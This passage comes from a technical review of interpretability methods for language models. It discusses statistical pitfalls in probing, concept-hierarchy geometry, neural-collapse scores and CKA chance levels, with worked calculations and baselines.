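Trying many probes and reporting only the best one also inflates held-out accuracy. With 100 balanced test examples and random labels, accuracy has a mean of 50 per cent and a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. A single probe would reach 64 per cent about once in 300 attempts, but probing a 32-layer model at ten token positions gives 320 attempts. If these were independent, the best accuracy would average about 64 per cent.

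The table gives the average accuracy of the best probe on random labels. These figures are calculations for independent probes, not experimental results:

| Number of independent probes | 100 test examples | 1,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 59% | 53% |
| 320 | 64% | 55% |

Real probes are far from independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar states and probes trained on similar states tend to make the same mistakes. If 320 correlated probes vary about as much as 20 independent ones, the best would reach about 59 per cent. The equivalent number of independent probes is hard to know in advance.

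The remedy is to choose the layer and position on data separate from the test set. Gao and colleagues trained on about 64 per cent of the examples, chose the layer on another 16 per cent (the validation set), and measured accuracy on the remaining 20 per cent (the test set). The chosen layer's validation accuracy is still inflated, but its test accuracy is not, because the test labels were not used to choose it. A small validation set may lead to a poor choice of layer, which lowers the reported accuracy.

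If there are too few examples for a third set, the researcher can shuffle the labels repeatedly, rerun the entire search after each shuffle, and record the best score. These scores give the correct chance level for the real best score, including the effect of correlated layers. Shuffling the labels only at the best-scoring layer would miss the effect of the search.

Choosing the best-scoring layer doesn't explain every high AUROC. Heidari and colleagues, for example, reported best-layer AUROCs for evaluation awareness that were all above 0.7. If scores were random, the AUROC with 100 texts in each group would have a standard error of about 0.04, and the best of 64 independent layers would average only about 0.60.

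Choices other than layer and position can have the same effect. Gao and colleagues derived a formula that relates a probe's accuracy to the number of examples per dimension, assuming idealised, normally distributed data. They tested a predictor based on the formula by varying the number of examples in 12 settings, and report a median rank correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual accuracy. That correlation is somewhat inflated because it is the best value over a grid of penalty strengths. The test is also lenient, since any formula in which accuracy rises with the number of examples would tend to get the ranking right.

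### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can do well on held-out text by memorising individual words, because most words in the test set also occur in the training set. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. For example, "walk" might always be tagged as an adverb and "the" as a verb. These tags have no grammatical pattern, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag goes with each word.

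Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97 per cent on real tags and 92 per cent on random ones, its selectivity is 5 points, and its high accuracy is weak evidence of how the model represents grammar. A simpler probe with scores of 96 and 70 per cent has a selectivity of 26 points. They found that popular probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, were not very selective.

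Cover's formula may explain why even a linear probe can memorise so much. Occurrences of a word tend to have similar states, so the effective number of points is closer to the number of different words than to the number of tokens. A vocabulary of 3,000 words gives 3,000 average states, and a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can fit any two-way labelling of them.

Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 against restricting probes, saying that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find because a weaker one underestimates how much information the hidden states contain about grammar. This is right if the goal is to measure that information, but they also point out that the question is partly trivial, because a model computes its hidden states from the text and the states therefore can't contain more information about the grammar than the text does. Most probing studies instead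 test whether the information is linearly decodable, which by definition requires restricting the probe.

Selectivity is also hard to use for comparing layers. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's first layer tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. The second layer may represent parts of speech better, or it may just retain less information about word identity, which would raise selectivity by lowering the control score.

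A control task with random labels works only if the same labelled units appear in both the training and test data. In a study of truthfulness, each example may be a new sentence, and the random label given to one sentence doesn't help predict the label of another. Any probe will then have a control accuracy of about 50 per cent on held-out sentences, so selectivity will be the ordinary accuracy minus a constant. The control would still reveal a faulty split between training and test data, but it wouldn't show whether the probe relies on topic, layout or particular words.

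### Untrained models, prompt tokens and random features

He et al. used several controls to test whether Pythia's hidden states contain the answer to a task before the model's own output does. One task was subject–verb agreement, where the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A probe on the hidden state at "cabinet" predicted whether the subject was singular or plural. Five-fold testing on 320 prompts left about 256 for training in each round. The largest model's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so training accuracy would have provided almost no evidence.

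At step 512 of 143,000, a probe on this model had a held-out accuracy of 0.93, while the model itself preferred the correct verb half the time, no better than chance. By step 2,000 the model chose correctly every time. Each control isolates a different explanation for the probe's early success:

| Input or labels given to the probe | What a high score would reveal |
|---|---|
| Hidden states at step 0, before training | The label is decodable from what a random network passes on |
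| The prompt's tokens alone | The label follows from which words occur |
| Random Gaussian features of the same size | The fitting or testing procedure produces the score by itself |
| Real hidden states with shuffled labels | As above, with the structure of the real states |

For simple agreement, the probe at step 0 scored 0.60 in the largest model and 0.45 in a smaller one, so most of the information became decodable during training. This was not true of two other kinds of task. One kind is number tasks, with prompts such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84? Answer:". Probes on the untrained network already scored 0.86 to 0.89 on these tasks. The final probes scored 0.99 to 1.00 and the model's own answers only 0.45 to 0.63, but given the untrained scores, this gap may not reflect knowledge that the model fails to express.

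An untrained network can't compare numbers, but its random weights carry traces of earlier tokens into the last state. Each number from 2 to 99 appears in many prompts, and the test sets contained new pairs of numbers but no new numbers. A probe could therefore learn a value for each number, much as it learns a tag for each word in a control task. For this reason, He and colleagues don't claim that the model encodes the comparison. Holding out some numbers entirely would be a stronger test.

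The other task shows why a probe on the prompt's tokens can't replace the step-0 control. After "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", the model should answer "Jane". Each prompt has a partner that contains the same words with the roles reversed, so a probe that uses only word counts can't tell the two apart and has an accuracy of 0.5. The probe on the untrained network scored 0.928, because the network's states also depend on word order. The word-count probe's result therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut in the prompt.

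Random Gaussian features contain no information about the prompts, so a probe trained on them should score 0.5 on held-out examples at any dimension. A score well above 0.5 would point to an error in the procedure, such as choosing settings on the test data. These features can't show whether the probe memorises words, because every prompt gets its own unrelated numbers. Assigning one random vector to each word and averaging the vectors over the prompt would test that.

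On the agreement task, the probes on tokens and on Gaussian features both stayed near chance. He and colleagues conclude that neither surface tokens nor classifier fitting explains the early success. The evidence about tokens is weaker than it seems, because they kept the singular and plural of each noun in the same fold, so a probe tested on "keys" had never seen "key" or "keys" in training. If each form is a single token, the token probe has no basis for a prediction and will score 0.5. A probe on the nouns' input vectors, as in Barenholtz's comparison for place names, would be a better control, because the vectors of different plural nouns may already have something in common.

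They also tested whether the output layer from any other stage of training could read the early states correctly. They chose the best output layer after scoring all the examples, which inflates its accuracy and so works against their conclusion. Even so, the best one was at chance at step 512, which makes it more convincing that a probe could decode the information but none of the output layers they tried could.

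## Concept hierarchies that also appear for nonsense categories

Researchers also compare the directions of different concepts, because the angles between them might show how a model organises what it has learned. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, report that in a whitened space the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the vector from "animal" to "mammal", and that the same is true of hundreds of other pairs of a general and a more specific concept. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found similar patterns for categories made up of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine".

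Both groups study the output layer, where a token's score is the dot product of its output vector with the final hidden state. Gemma 2B, the main model in the dispute, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and a hidden state with 2,048 dimensions, so a concept with 100 words has far fewer examples than dimensions.

### Why "animal" should be perpendicular to "mammal minus animal"

Let γ(y) be the output vector of token y and λ the final hidden state. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Adding a vector v to λ therefore changes the log odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)) for any input text.

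According to Park and colleagues, if the vector v represents "animal", adding it should make animal words more likely relative to other words. It shouldn't make "dog" more likely relative to "eagle", because then it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". So all animal words must have the same dot product with v, and all other words must share a different one, which we can set to zero by choosing the origin. If the dot product is 3 for every animal word and 0 for the rest, adding v multiplies the odds of "dog" against "chair" by e³, or about 20, and leaves the odds of "dog" against "eagle" unchanged.

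The right angle follows from the same requirement. The vector "mammal minus animal" moves probability from other animals to mammals. If the animal vector had a component along it, adding "animal" would also favour mammals over birds. The theorem also covers related cases, in which "animal" and "animal minus plant" are both perpendicular to "bird minus mammal". For a category with several values, such as mammal, bird and fish, the paper uses the polytope whose corners are the concept vectors, which is a triangle for three concepts and a tetrahedron for four.

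This argument needs a way to measure angles between concept vectors, and the model's predictions don't supply one. As in Cain's image classifiers, an invertible map can change the angles without changing any prediction, provided that the rest of the model compensates for it. Park and colleagues therefore use a "causal inner product" from an earlier paper by three of them. Under this inner product, concepts that can vary independently, such as the sex of a character and the language of the text, are perpendicular. They estimate it by whitening the output vectors:

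g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here E[γ] and Cov(γ) are the mean and covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. After this step, the ordinary dot product serves as the causal inner product.

The theorem only describes what must be true if such vectors exist. Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce exact ones, so the evidence has to come from vectors estimated from real words.

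### Vectors for 957 WordNet concepts

The concepts come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations. A concept's word list contains the words of all its descendants, so "dog" is on the lists for both "mammal" and "animal". The lists also include plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. Keeping only the concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

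For each list they computed the mean m of the whitened vectors and their covariance matrix C. The concept's direction u is C⁻¹m scaled to length 1, and its vector is

ℓ = (u·m) u

The direction u favours axes along which the words vary little, as do the variance-adjusted probes of Sadeghi and Becker. The length of ℓ is the words' average projection onto u. Fifty words are too few to determine a covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions, so they used an estimator that pulls C towards equal variance in every direction. They note that the resulting vector is similar to the plain mean m, so m is a good substitute for calculations by hand.

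The cosine between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to zero across the noun hierarchy. The same was true for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3 8B.

Centring the output vectors without whitening them gave cosines that were no longer close to zero. Both sides of the dispute expect this result, so it can't settle whether whitening reveals the right angles, as the theory's supporters claim, or creates them, as its critics claim.

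### Toasters, joy and untrained weights

Golechha and colleagues ran the original code with the same settings on other word lists, including five categories of about a hundred unrelated words each and emotion words in groups such as joy and sadness. They also kept the animal lists but replaced Gemma's trained output vectors with random ones. The plots looked much the same each time, and the researchers concluded that the right angles and polytopes are a trivial consequence of whitening and high dimension.

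A reader's comment under the critique points out that the words plotted on each axis are the same words used to define it, so the plots could hardly look different. Every mammal word helps determine both the "animal" and "mammal" vectors, so it scores high on both. The commenter adds that the plotting code seems to remove the "mammal" vector's component along "animal". If so, the plotted axes are perpendicular whatever the angle between the original vectors.

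Whitened vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction, so their squared length averages d, the number of dimensions. The mean of N unrelated words has a squared length of about d/N, because their vectors are nearly perpendicular. Each of the N words then has a projection of about √(d/N) onto the direction of that mean, while other words average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For 100 words in 2,048 dimensions, √(d/N) is 4.5, so a list of 100 unrelated words forms a cluster 4.5 standard deviations from the rest of the vocabulary, on an axis that carries no information about any other word. A probe's perfect accuracy on its own training examples can be uninformative for the same reason.

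The emotion plot is a weaker objection than the nonsense plot. The theory of Park and colleagues implies that joy words should fall around zero on the sadness axis, because the sadness vector separates sad words from all other words, whether "bliss" or "table". Golechha and colleagues found joy words scattered around zero, but argue that they should be negative because joy and sadness are opposites. To move from sadness to joy, one would add the difference between the two concept vectors, so it doesn't follow that the transformation makes "steering both ways impossible", as they claim. The plot doesn't support the theory either, because nonsense lists also leave words outside the list around zero.

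### Six tokens in six dimensions

Golechha and colleagues begin their theoretical argument with a model that has as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the output vectors perpendicular, whatever their original angles. Their example uses the letters a to f as tokens, calling a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". They divide the bleggs into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c). These nonsense names have no connection with how the model uses the letters.

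If each whitened token lies along its own axis with length 1, the mean of a category's tokens meets the definition of a concept vector. Every blegg has a dot product of 1/3 with the blegg vector, and every rube has 0. The vectors are:

| Vector | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blegg | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lant minus blegg | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
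| Nant minus lant | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rube minus blegg | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The dot product of "blegg" with "lant minus blegg" is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The product of "blegg" with "nant minus lant" is −1/3 + 1/3 = 0, and so is that of "rube minus blegg" with "nant minus lant", with the signs reversed. Any other way of grouping the six letters would pass the same tests. (Strictly, whitening also subtracts the mean, which leaves six tokens only five dimensions and rules out exact right angles between all of them. The three results still hold, because the numbers in each difference vector add up to zero.)

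Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues argue that the theorem will still hold approximately for invented categories, because the cosine between random vectors in d dimensions typically differs from zero by only 1/√d, or 0.022 in Gemma.

Nearly perpendicular words are only half of the explanation, however. The other half is that the child's list lies inside the parent's. The quantity in question is

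(child − parent)·parent = child·parent − ‖parent‖²

For two unrelated vectors, the first term is about zero and the second is not, so the result is far from zero. Suppose instead that the parent has N unrelated words and the child has n of them. The parent's squared length is d/N. The dot product of the two means includes the product of each shared word's vector with itself, which gives n × d/(nN) = d/N, so the two terms cancel. Park and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix. If the word vectors are independent and normally distributed, the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent vector has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.022, whatever the words mean.

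The same arithmetic applies to their test of steering. They scaled the difference between two parent concepts to length 1, added it to the final hidden state, and computed the change in log odds between pairs of words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over pairs:

| Vector added | Change between the parents' words | Pair of child concepts | Change between the children's words |
|---|---|---|---|
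| Animal minus plant | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Reptile against mammal | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Solid minus fluid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Food against crystal | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Contestant minus scientist | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Player against athlete | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the vectors change the intended concept and barely affect the others. But nonsense categories would produce the same overall pattern, because the vectors come from the same words that the test then uses, and the change in log odds is a dot product between them. With two lists of 100 unrelated words, the average change would be about √(d/100 + d/100) = 6.4 between the lists and 0 between words on the same list, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 for words on the same list.

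The largest figure, 14.42, probably reflects something real, because two unrelated lists of 50 words, the shortest allowed, would give only about 9.1. Whether 5.13 exceeds its baseline depends on how many plant and animal words there are. The claim that other concepts barely change is true only on average. A standard deviation of 1.22 means adding "animal minus plant" typically multiplies or divides the odds between a particular reptile word and a particular mammal word by about 3.

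### Polytopes and convex hulls

The polytope result has an even simpler explanation, which is that any three points not on a line form a triangle and any four points not on a plane form a tetrahedron. The vectors for four lists of random words will therefore form a tetrahedron, just as the vectors for mammals, birds, fish and reptiles do.

Golechha and colleagues put this in terms of the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the corner vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Categories would fail to form a proper polytope if one concept vector lay inside the hull of the others. But the hull of k vectors has at most k − 1 dimensions. A triangle has no volume, so a random point in a room has probability zero of lying on it. Likewise, a random vector in 2,048 dimensions has probability zero of lying in the hull of four or five concept vectors, apart from rounding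 error. The paper also cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi to show that the hull would need an enormous number of corners before it was likely to contain a new random vector.

The proof assumes vectors of equal length, for which the result doesn't require high dimension. A weighted average of different points on a circle always lies inside the circle, so no other point on the circle can belong to their convex hull. Real concept vectors differ in length, so the argument from dimension is needed for them.

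If all of a parent concept's words are divided among its children's lists without overlap, the parent's mean vector is a weighted average of the children's mean vectors. It therefore lies exactly within their convex hull, both for real categories such as animals and for nonsense categories.

Park and colleagues make a more specific, nontrivial prediction. All mammal words should project to a single corner of the polytope, all bird words to another, and words outside the category to zero. In their plots, the words only cluster around the corners. A fair test would plot words that were not used to estimate the corners, because there is no reason to expect new members of a nonsense category to project near its corner rather than to zero.

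### Random parents and shuffled vectors

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that Park and colleagues added new baselines to their paper after an early version of the criticism appeared in 2024. In one, they replaced each child's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosines were then far from zero, which they took as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the right angles.

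This baseline doesn't answer the criticism. Lee and colleagues point out that the contrast arises mostly because the random vector has nonzero length. For example, a child c = (0, 1) is perpendicular to an unrelated parent r = (1, 0), but c − r = (−1, 1) has a cosine of −0.71 with r because r has been subtracted from c. Unrelated vectors are therefore expected to fail this test in high dimensions. Nonsense categories pass it because their lists are nested, and choosing a random parent removes both the nesting and the meaning.

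The other baseline is better. Park and colleagues kept the word lists and shuffled the output vectors, so that "dog" might receive the vector of "sandwich". This preserves the nesting and the overall distribution of vectors but destroys the connection between words and meanings:

| Measurement | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of child minus parent with parent, all words | near 0 | near 0 |
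| The same, with separate samples of 70 per cent of the words | near 0 | about −0.2 |
| Projection of held-out words onto their concept's vector (training average = 1) | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cosine between siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" | clearly positive | near 0 |

In the first row, the real hierarchy does no better than a nonsense one, so the original result on right angles is not evidence of semantic structure. Park and colleagues recognised this and sampled 70 per cent of each concept's words separately, so that a parent's sample no longer contained every word in its child's sample. The cosines then stayed near zero for the real hierarchy but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled one, which is roughly nine standard deviations from zero, based on the spread for random vectors. Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles do reflect meaning.

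The value of −0.2 follows from the sampling. With fewer words, the parent's squared length rises from d/N to d/(0.7N). The expected dot product between child and parent stays at d/N, because the samples share fewer words but also average over fewer. Subtracting the squared length from the dot product therefore gives a negative number instead of zero. For unrelated words, the expected cosine is about −0.21 if the child has two fifths of the parent's words and −0.10 if it has a tenth.

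Real concept vectors don't shift in this way because the words on a list have something in common, and any 70 per cent of them are enough to show it. The test shows that the vectors are stable, and so better than random ones, but it doesn't show that the right angle depends on a sensible hierarchy.

A nonsense parent category made from two real ones can also pass the stricter test. Suppose "birds or tools" is the parent of "birds", the lists of birds and tools are equally long, and their mean vectors B and T are perpendicular and have the same length. The parent's mean is (B + T)/2, and "birds" minus the parent is (B − T)/2. Their dot product is (‖B‖² − ‖T‖²)/4, which is zero. Using separate samples would barely change this, because B and T are stable across samples.

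There is also a more general reason to expect values around zero. If a parent's children cover its words without overlapping, the child-minus-parent vectors average to zero when weighted by the number of words in each child, so their dot products with the parent do too. This is true of any vectors, whitened or not. The spread of the individual cosines around zero would be more informative, especially compared with the spread for parents like "birds or tools".

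The last two rows of the table are the strongest evidence in the paper. The held-out words show that members of a WordNet concept share a direction, because a nonsense list can't be used to predict where a new member will lie. The sibling cosines can't come from nesting, because "mammal" and "bird" have no words in common. They suggest that the two vectors share an "animal" component. These findings are less surprising than a geometry of right angles, since static word vectors also place related words near one another.

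But the projections near 1 may be too high. The lists contain several forms of each word, such as "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs". If the split treated these as separate words, most test words had another form in the training set. If each word has four forms whose whitened vectors have a pairwise cosine of 0.5, held-out forms from a list of otherwise unrelated words would have an average projection of about 0.5 rather than 0. The shuffled baseline doesn't reveal this, because shuffling gives the four forms unrelated vectors. A better baseline would shuffle whole words and keep their forms together, much as He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of their split. It would also bring the −0.2 closer to zero.

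### Where a real hierarchy could come from

Later work has used the result in several ways, some of which don't depend on the disputed part. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) constructs concept vectors so that each child-minus-parent vector is exactly perpendicular to the parent, with siblings at the corners of a regular simplex. This is a design choice for a new system, and it would be reasonable even if language models had no such geometry.

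*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) relies on whitening. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. The one trained on Gemma-style output vectors without whitening learned no meaningful features, judging by the words that activated each feature most. This is a good practical reason to whiten, but it doesn't test whether the right angles are meaningful, because a transformation can make features easier to find and also make unrelated concepts perpendicular.

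The theory covers only the output layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, and only concepts whose words are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) therefore studies intermediate layers and longer names, such as "Babe Ruth" for a baseball player. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that the pattern holds at every layer. Averaged over layers and WordNet pairs, the cosine between the child and parent vectors was about 0.72, and the cosine between their difference (child minus parent) and the parent vector was about 0.

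If those concept vectors are averages over nested lists, unrelated words would also give the zero. The 0.72 is more informative. For unrelated words, the cosine between a child with n words and a parent with N words is √(n/N), which reaches 0.72 only if the child has 52 per cent of the parent's words. Most WordNet children probably have a smaller share, so 0.72 may well exceed the baseline, but confirming this would require the actual list sizes.

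Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer the best evidence so far for a real hierarchy in the output vectors, and it doesn't rest on right angles. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near one another in text. In their fit for a small tree of organisms, the strength of this association falls with the distance between two words in the tree:

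f(distance) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance)

In simple word vectors such as word2vec, the dot products between words approximately follow these associations. Among the words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", each has an association of 1.967 with itself, 0.166 with its sibling at distance 2, and 0.014 with each of its two cousins at distance 4. The contrast between plants and animals then has a strength of 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.105, and the contrast between birds and fish has a strength of 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801. The broader contrast is stronger, so it should appear in an earlier principal component.

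Nava and Wyart prove that this order from broad to fine holds for whole trees if the association is positive and falls steadily with distance. They confirm it in word2vec for many small trees from WordNet and report that Gemma 2B's output vectors follow the same order closely. Nothing would make shuffled vectors separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish, so this pattern, unlike the right angles, would not appear for nonsense categories.

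Their explanation also weakens Park and colleagues' interpretation. Word2vec learns only which words occur together, and its training does not require it to raise the probability of animal words without favouring mammals. If the same geometry appears in word2vec, a language model could acquire it from word statistics alone, without any mechanism dedicated to hierarchies.

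## Similarity scores whose chance level depends on the width of the model

Most of the dispute over concept hierarchies concerned a single model, so the number of dimensions stayed fixed. But studies of scale compare models whose hidden states have from 512 to 8,192 dimensions. Many scores change with this width even if nothing else differs, and the change can easily be mistaken for an effect of scale.

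*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports errors of this kind in an earlier version of the same work, which Abrahao submitted and then withdrew before review, and explains four pitfalls in an appendix. Neural collapse is a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in image classifiers in 2020. Late in training, the hidden states of each class shrink towards their mean, and the class means spread out evenly, with equal lengths and equal angles between them. The earlier version claimed that language models develop the same pattern for categories of tokens, and that larger models come closer to it.

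The data are hidden states from near the end of 14 models in the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Abrahao groups the states by the token that comes next and averages each group, then sorts the averages into ten categories using k-means, which puts nearby points together.

### A score that depends on the unit of length

The usual measure of collapse is V/D², where V is the variance within a class and D is the distance between class means. Both V and D² are squared lengths, so the units cancel. The earlier version used V/D⁴. Doubling every hidden state multiplies V by 4 and D⁴ by 16, so this score falls to a quarter even though the angles and relative distances don't change.

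The largest Pythia model has 4,096 dimensions, eight times as many as the smallest, which has 512. If typical lengths grow in proportion to width, V becomes 64 times as large and D⁴ becomes 4,096 times as large, so the score falls by a factor of 64 even though the shape of the data hasn't changed. The earlier version reported a 145-fold improvement with scale. Abrahao attributes a factor of 64 to width, which leaves a factor of about 2.3.

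The factor of 64 depends on how lengths grow. If coordinates kept the same typical size, lengths would grow only with the square root of the width, and the factor would be 8. Real models follow neither rule reliably, since the scale of hidden states varies greatly between model families. V/D² provides better evidence. Its rank correlation with model size in the seven Pythia models is +0.64, and higher values mean less collapse, so the trend is flat or slightly reversed.

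The earlier version had a control for the clustering step. It replaced the k-means categories with parts of speech, and the improvement with scale was still there. But the control used the same score and so had the same error. With V/D², the correlation for parts of speech is +0.46 in Pythia and +1.0 in Qwen2.5. (There are only three Qwen2.5 models, and three models fall into perfect order by chance one time in six.)

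### Why ten centred vectors average −0.11

The second pitfall concerns the angles between category means. In a regular simplex, K vectors of equal length have a pairwise cosine of −1/(K − 1), which is −0.111 for ten categories. The earlier version reported a mean cosine of about −0.10 and took this as a sign of a simplex.

The result follows from centring alone. Let v₁ to v_K be vectors from which their average has been subtracted, so that they add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is then also zero:

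0 = Σ ‖v_k‖² + Σ_{j≠k} v_j·v_k

If every vector has length r, the first sum is Kr². The second has K(K − 1) terms, each equal to r² times a cosine, so it is K(K − 1)r² times the mean cosine. Therefore

mean cosine = −1/(K − 1)

This derivation does not involve training. The four vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) form a flat cross, with a cosine of 0 between neighbours and −1 between opposites. Their mean cosine is −1/3, the same as for the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Abrahao found that random groupings of the tokens scored at least as well as the learned categories. Real data match −0.111 only approximately because the vectors differ in length and Abrahao centred them on an average that gives frequent categories more weight.

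The spread of the cosines distinguishes the cross from the tetrahedron, and Abrahao recommends reporting it, but it also has to be compared with a chance level. Ten independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and after centring their cosines all lie close to −0.111, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Unstructured data in a wide model therefore look almost exactly like a regular simplex.

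The same identity undermines a method for choosing layers. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) computed 21 centred emotion vectors at each layer of 12 models and chose the layer with the lowest mean cosine, where it considered the emotions "maximally separated". The mean cosine of any 21 vectors can't be lower than −1/20, because the squared length of a sum of unit vectors can't be negative. Centred vectors of equal length always reach this minimum. Any difference between layers must therefore come from unequal lengths, so the mean cosine is a poor measure of how well a layer separates emotions.

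### Clusters in a cloud without clusters

To show that the ten categories were real, the earlier work compared V/D² for the k-means categories with its value after shuffling the tokens among them. The ratio between the two values was in the hundreds under some versions of the score. Shuffling is too weak a control here, because k-means forms groups with low internal variance even when the data has no clusters. For example, k-means with two groups splits a single bell curve in the middle, which reduces the variance within the groups to 36 per cent of the total.

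Abrahao's stricter control is a spectrum-matched null. It consists of random points drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix as the real token averages. The artificial cloud is stretched by the same amounts in the same directions but has no separate groups. Running k-means on it and computing the same ratio shows how much of the original result comes from the overall shape of the data:

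| Tokens covered | Ratio in real data | Ratio in matched random data |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 20–31 | 12–25 |
| About 25,000 | 703–865 | 458–769 |

The real ratios are 1.1 to 1.75 times the random ones. Their growth between the two rows has little to do with language, because a larger vocabulary raises the ratio even when tokens are assigned to categories at random. If n tokens are shuffled among K categories, each category mean averages n/K tokens, so the means move closer together as n grows. The expected V/D² is then about n/(2K), which is 26 for 525 tokens and 1,250 for 25,000.

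This null is conservative, as Abrahao points out. If real categories cause the data to spread along certain directions, the random cloud has the same spread, so the comparison doesn't count it as category structure. The factor of 1.1 to 1.75 is therefore a lower bound on the structure due to categories. Untrained models have about a tenth as much category structure as trained ones, so training does produce some. However, the comparison removes the evidence that the tokens form sharply separate groups.

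### Missing tokens, and what replaced the old claims

The fourth pitfall comes from a fallback value, not from width. Abrahao built a detector for unfamiliar documents from the distances between tokens and category means, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97. But only about 500 frequent tokens had a distance. All other tokens received the same fallback value, and unfamiliar documents contained more of them. When Abrahao scored only the tokens with real distances, the AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.45. Changing the fallback value alone moved it anywhere from 0.5 to 0.97.

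The new version reports shares of variance, which have no units. In 13 of the 14 models, 79 to 91 per cent of the variance is between hidden states that precede the same token. Differences between tokens within a category account for 4 to 13 per cent, and differences between the ten categories for 4 to 12 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with those of Houghton and colleagues, who grouped states by the current word instead of the next one. The shares show no consistent trend with model size in any family. The between-category share still needs a matched null, because k-means forms categories that make it large, though part-of-speech categories give a broadly similar division of the variance.

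In Pythia, the share for categories rose to between 0.15 and 0.21 early in training, fell to about 0.06, and partly recovered in four of six model sizes. Abrahao registered a prediction that OLMo-2 1B would show the same pattern, and fixed four criteria before extracting any trained checkpoint. Three were met, with the share at 0.201 after a billion training tokens, 0.083 after 21 billion and 0.124 after 1.3 trillion. The fourth required V/D² to rise by a factor of 1.3 from its early minimum. It rose by a factor of 1.21, which Abrahao reports as a failure.

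### Wide models look alike

Comparing two models directly raises the same problem. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve. Part of their evidence was that better language models had hidden states more similar to those of vision models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tests how much of the increase in similarity comes from width and depth.

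A standard score for such comparisons is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Like the score that Wang and colleagues used for captions and images, it is the cosine between two tables of similarities. Each table holds the dot products between one model's centred hidden states for every pair of n inputs. If X and Y hold the centred states, one row per input, CKA equals

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of states is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. It doesn't require the models to have the same width.

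For unrelated models, one might expect a CKA of 0. Suppose both have d dimensions, all with a variance of 1 and no correlations. Dividing XᵀY by n − 1 gives a table of d² covariances between unrelated coordinates. Each averages zero, but in a finite sample its square averages 1/(n − 1), so the squares add up to about d²/n. A similar calculation for the denominator gives d + d²/n. The chance level is therefore about

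(d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d/(n + d)

The chance score is close to d/n when the number of inputs, n, is much larger than the number of dimensions, d. Gröger and colleagues derive the same order of magnitude. In a very wide space, the vectors for different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so each model's table of similarities between inputs has large values only on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. Two such tables therefore look alike whatever the models have learned.

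The inflation also affects models that do have something in common. If the CKA with unlimited data would be 0.2, the same calculation gives these expected values for n = 1,024:

| Width of both models | Chance level | Raw CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.20 |

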